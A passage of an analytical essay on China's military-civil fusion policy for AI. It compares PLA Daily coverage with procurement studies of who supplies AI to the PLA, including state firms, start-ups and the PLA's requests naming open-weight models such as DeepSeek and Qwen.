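Civilian AI does appear in the sample, mostly as something to learn from or to doubt. Some contributors wanted to use language models such as ChatGPT to help plan operations. Others doubted that methods which had worked for internet data, speech recognition and self-driving cars would work as well in combat, where the data are unlabelled, incomplete and full of enemy deception. These doubts matter for fusion because the policy is based on the assumption that commercial methods will transfer. Takagi does not report whether the doubters wanted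 companies to get better access to military data or wanted the army to do the work itself.

Theory articles are also only a small part of the newspaper, so a report like the one in March 2025, in which delegates asked for procurement reform, would probably not have been in the sample.

The other study, *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence* (Wang, Lathrop and colleagues, 2026), comes from RAND, an American research organisation. It reviewed more than 100 items published between January 2024 and July 2025, drawing on 16 academic journals and on keyword searches for news and commentary, including articles in PLA Daily. The newspaper ran one or two articles a month, or between 19 and 38 over the 19 months, on how AI can strengthen kill chains, the sequences of steps from finding a target to striking it.

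Wang and colleagues mention writers from an air defence brigade, a combined-arms brigade, a provincial military district and military academies. They mention none from a company or a civilian university, though their list gives only examples. The RAND team focused on kill chains and logistics, and left the PLA's AI contracts to other researchers. An article about helping start-ups win military work would have fitted neither of its main topics.

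Takagi counted every theory article that mentioned military AI and found 132, or 11 a month. RAND counted only those on a single use of military AI and found one or two a month. Because the studies counted different things, the lower figure is not evidence of a decline. Neither study covers 2020 to 2022, when the official vocabulary was changing.

East View's archive covers those years, but a search for 军民融合 alone would mostly show how quickly the editors adopted the new vocabulary. To find out whether PLA Daily lost interest in civilian AI, a researcher would also have to search for the phrases that replaced 军民融合 and read the articles to see whether they discuss civilian suppliers.

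## How does the coverage compare with what the army buys, and from whom?

The army's dealings with civilian AI suppliers are documented outside PLA Daily, first in partnership announcements and later in public procurement notices. These show that the army buys from newcomers, mostly in small amounts, while the largest contracts still go to state companies.

### Partnerships of the fusion years

The PLA had links with civilian AI companies before Xi gave his fusion speech in March 2017. In February 2014 the defence industry regulator granted iFlytek, a Chinese speech-recognition company, a licence to research and produce military equipment, valid until 2019. iFlytek then apparently worked with the PLA on a speech recognition and synthesis module that could help process intelligence. The army's former Shenyang Military Region, near the North Korean border, used machine translation from another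 company, YaTrans. Speech and translation were easy places to start because the civilian and military tasks are nearly the same.

Hikvision is a more doubtful example of fusion because it belonged to an institute of China Electronics Technology Group Corporation (CETC), a state defence conglomerate. The army's former General Armaments Department used the company's video technology to record and analyse training exercises.

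In late 2016 North China University of Technology and a private company, Zhongbo Longhui, set up a Military-Civil Fusion Intelligent Equipment Research Institute. Backed by equipment bodies from the navy, army and Rocket Force, it was to work on AI, robotics, unmanned systems and "military brain science". In the summer of 2017 Tsinghua University announced plans for a military-civil fusion laboratory for advanced defence technology, including AI. These announcements are good evidence of intent, but they don't show that the military ever used the results.

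Tsinghua's vice president, You Zheng, was more concrete in a June 2018 article on the "road of military-civil fusion" for AI. *Tsinghua's Approach to Military-Civil Fusion in Artificial Intelligence* (2018), published by the Washington think tank CNAS, includes the article's opening in English. You Zheng called the university "duty bound" to serve the national AI strategy and cited its credentials: a research group dating from 1978, a state laboratory from 1990 and the team led by the computer scientist Zhang Bo.

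That team's project on AI for humans and machines operating together in combat had more than 100 million yuan (about $15 million) in funding from the Central Military Commission's Science and Technology Commission, which Liu Guozhi directed. You Zheng also praised the team's work on attacking and defending deep-learning systems, and its three titles in a competition that Google organized. A vice president has good reason to advertise a university's service to the state, but the named funder and sum make this firmer evidence than a slogan.

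### Who won the contracts

The best public data on who sells AI to the PLA are from 2023 and 2024, when officials were using the term "military-civil fusion" less often in public. *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (2025), by McFaul, Bresnick and Chou of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), analyses 2,857 public notices of AI-related contract awards from those two years. The buyer was the PLA in most cases and a state defence company in a few.

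The team searched procurement notices for a long list of Chinese AI terms. They then checked each result for keywords in the project title and asked an OpenAI model whether the purchase fit a written definition. A person decided the cases in which the two tests disagreed. The definition includes drones, AI chips and data processing as well as machine learning, but excludes medical systems. The title keywords include ordinary words such as "data", "server" and "analysis", so some of these contracts may be closer to routine computing than to the intelligentized warfare discussed in PLA Daily's essays.

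At least 3,789 organisations bid for contracts and 1,560 won at least one. McFaul and colleagues credited subsidiaries' contracts to their parent companies where the subsidiaries named their parents, then studied the 338 organisations that had won at least two contracts. They sorted these into state-owned companies, research institutions and "nontraditional vendors", meaning companies that do not report state ownership.

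| Type of supplier | Organisations | Contracts | Disclosed value | Average contract |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State-owned companies | 40 | about 410 | $242.9 million | $747,340 |
| Research institutions | 55 | 423 | $43.4 million | $161,438 |
| Nontraditional vendors | 243 | 764 | $100.8 million | $170,048 |

The first two figures for state companies are derived from the study's other numbers. Nontraditional vendors won nearly half of these contracts, but state companies received about 63 per cent of the disclosed money, compared with 26 per cent for nontraditional vendors and 11 per cent for research institutions. The table excludes the 1,222 organisations that won a single contract, because the team did not sort them by type. More than a third of the research institutions' contracts had no published price, compared with about a fifth for the other two groups.

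CETC won 90 contracts, more than any other state company. Eleven of the fifteen most successful organisations were state companies or research institutions with defence ties. Affiliates of the Chinese Academy of Sciences won 92 contracts, and the "Seven Sons of National Defence", a group of universities close to the arms industry, won 114.

iFlytek Digital was the only nontraditional vendor to reach 20 contracts. Its projects included a speech-processing and translation system and a decision-support system. Reports indicate that iFlytek sold its stake in the company in 2021, but iFlytek executives were among the people behind the new owners. iFlytek, which got its military licence in 2014, was thus still closely linked to one of the army's leading AI suppliers a decade later. The public record shows little continuity beyond this.

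Tsinghua won seven contracts, including one for software that generates virtual targets to confront the AI on drones. The $15 million project that You Zheng described is worth about a third of the total that the 55 research institutions disclosed for the two years. That project may have been exceptional, but it seems more likely that much of the military's money for university research never appears in such notices.

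A nontraditional company can still have close ties to the state. A former deputy director of a state aircraft design institute founded the drone maker Sichuan Tengden in 2016, and two provincial-level governments invested in it. Tengden sold the PLA Rocket Force the TB-001, a medium-sized combat drone, in one of the first known cases of a company outside the state sector supplying a complete weapons system. The sale is a success for fusion, though an odd one, since much of the expertise came from the state arms industry.

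Public notices also leave out classified contracts. This probably hides more of the state companies' business than anyone else's, because state companies still make most major weapons. Newcomers that work as subcontractors can be missing too. One maker of training systems told 科技日报 in 2018 that it had to sell through a partner, and in such cases the award notice may name only the partner. The published contracts with prices total $535.5 million over two years, a tiny part of a military budget of several hundred billion dollars a year.

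### What the army asked for

The PLA's requests for proposals give a better idea of what it wanted than award notices, which record what it bought. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) examined more than 9,000 AI-related requests from the same two years, concentrating on command, communications, cyber operations, intelligence and targeting. PLA buyers wanted software to support commanders' decisions, tools to find American ships and submarines, and ways to make and detect deepfakes. One request was for a system that could control more than 80 aircraft at once over more than 200 miles.

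Most of the budgets were small, and many schedules ran to only three to six months. Probasco and colleagues found no requests for major weapons. They take the short schedules as a sign of experimentation, and the surprising amount of sensitive detail as an attempt to reach commercial firms that had never worked for the military. That detail is much more useful to a start-up than the broad fields in the industry ministry's 2018 catalogue.

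Outsiders can't check the quotations, because the requests are no longer online and the researchers withheld references to individual documents. Comparing the 9,000 requests with the 2,857 awards also doesn't give a success rate, because the researchers assembled the two collections separately and the PLA does not publish every award.

The requests do fit PLA Daily's theory pages. Military decision-making was the most common use of AI in Takagi's sample, and decision support is also prominent in the requests. According to Probasco and colleagues, the PLA sees such software partly as a way to compensate for weaknesses in its officer corps. But the comparison is loose, because the CSET team chose to study command and intelligence and did not count requests by type.

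### DeepSeek, Qwen and the companies behind them

Newer procurement records that name commercial AI models appear in a joint report that two committees of the US House of Representatives published on 20 November 2026. The report is mainly about American business. Its announcement, the House Select Committee on China's *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models* (2026), describes an inquiry into how American companies build Chinese open-weight models into their products. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own computers.

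The committees' chairmen, both Republicans, were arguing for restrictions. Their foreword (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026) compares the models to Huawei's telecoms equipment, which Congress later paid $5 billion to remove. *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House* (Smalley, 2026) reports that their findings came from hearings, classified briefings and agency advisories. The military purchasing records are more specific than the rhetoric around them, and *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026), by the Indian news agency IANS, describes five of these records.

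| Date | Models named | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Zhipu's GLM | A military office network, with local adaptation |
| January 2026 | Alibaba's Qwen and DeepSeek | Servers for an "intelligent command information system" |
| May 2026 | DeepSeek, Qwen, Moonshot AI's Kimi and MiniMax's models | Developing software and AI agents on a network without internet access |
| 2 July 2026 | DeepSeek or Qwen | Medical records and help with clinical decisions |
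| 10 July 2026 | DeepSeek | A training range for cyber operations, including "intelligent attack" |

The May document was a request for comments, not an order. Republic World (2025), another Indian outlet, had earlier reported on a letter from American lawmakers that cited PLA requests from April to October 2025 for tools built on DeepSeek. So more than one office was interested. However, the committees did not identify a live operation in which the PLA had used DeepSeek.

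According to the committees, people associated with a cyber intelligence bureau of the PLA visited Zhipu's Beijing headquarters several times, most recently in August 2026. The committees had "moderate confidence" that the visits indicated a channel between the bureau and the company, but did not say what the visitors discussed. The visits could have been for joint work, a sales pitch or an evaluation of the product, and the purchasing records do not show which.

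Those records also contain little evidence about whether DeepSeek or Alibaba cooperated. Airbnb and DoorDash told the committees that they had neither paid a Chinese model developer nor signed a commercial agreement with one, and a military unit can download the same models on the same terms. The unit still needs someone to supply the servers and adapt the software, and most of the money may go to that work. The models' developer needs no secrecy clearance or military contract, and may not know about the project. This avoids the delays that small firms complained of in 2018, but it falls well short of the organised partnership that Xi had called for.

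### Has fusion worked?

The optimistic case for fusion starts with the number of new companies. Two-thirds of the nontraditional vendors were founded after 2010, including 73 between 2015 and 2017, when fusion was rising up the national agenda. These companies won 61 per cent of the contracts they are known to have bid for, almost the same as the 63 per cent for state companies. A small public contract can also lead to larger invitation-only ones. Contract value may be a poor measure of importance, since a cheap algorithm can matter more than an expensive server room. In her 2023 testimony, Kania told American policymakers to treat fusion as a consequential part of China's strategy, with perhaps its greatest effect in new domains and technologies such as AI.

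Sceptics can point out that, in the same study, state companies and established defence institutes still lead, even in a technology where the arms industry had no head start. McFaul and colleagues accept that newcomers face high barriers and that state companies remain shielded from competition, above all in major weapons. The private suppliers they profile are firms such as iFlytek Digital, the satellite-data company PIESAT and the drone maker JOUAV, rather than the internet giants that PLA Daily admired in 2018. Only five of the 338 leading suppliers are headquartered in Zhejiang, an AI centre and home to Alibaba and DeepSeek.

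Less evidence supports the idea that private firms are reluctant to work with the PLA. Thousands of organisations bid for its contracts, which can bring higher margins, subsidies and prestige. Companies and universities with foreign partners do have something to lose. The United States put iFlytek on its trade blacklist in 2019, and after a congressional report in 2024 the University of Michigan ended its partnership with Shanghai Jiao Tong University, and the University of California, Berkeley ended its partnership with Tsinghua. Reluctance probably explains the behaviour of some large companies better than that of small ones.

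Nobody has published a comparable set of contracts from before 2015, which would decide the argument. Probasco and colleagues write that the earlier CSET study found China's military AI suppliers had "indeed diversified", but two years of data are not enough to establish that. McFaul and colleagues were more careful and said it was unclear whether fusion policy had produced the pattern. The policy's supporters can fairly say that civilian firms now have a real place in the army's market for software and drones, but it would be premature to say that those firms have ended the state companies' dominance of defence.

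### Which of the newspaper's claims the data can test

The army is paying hundreds of civilian organisations, which strongly supports the claim that they have AI it can use. The data tell us less about barriers to entry, which the newspaper's contributors acknowledged in the late 2010s and which delegates were still asking the authorities to lower in March 2025. Each notice lists at most three bidders and leaves out firms that never got clearance, so the similar success rates don't establish that the contest is fair.

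Liu Guozhi's complaint about duplicated work is also hard to check from the contracts. Thousands of small orders from separate units could reflect either duplication or healthy experimentation. The contracts are nearly useless for assessing the army's specialists, because they do not record whom it recruited or trained.

Procurement records cannot test the essayists' larger claim that AI will decide future wars. A contract for a command system shows only that a unit agreed to pay for one. The software may have failed its tests, or commanders may have ignored it. The contracts also cannot show that PLA Daily influenced a purchase, because the officers who placed the orders were receiving instructions from Xi, the Central Military Commission and their own superiors as well.
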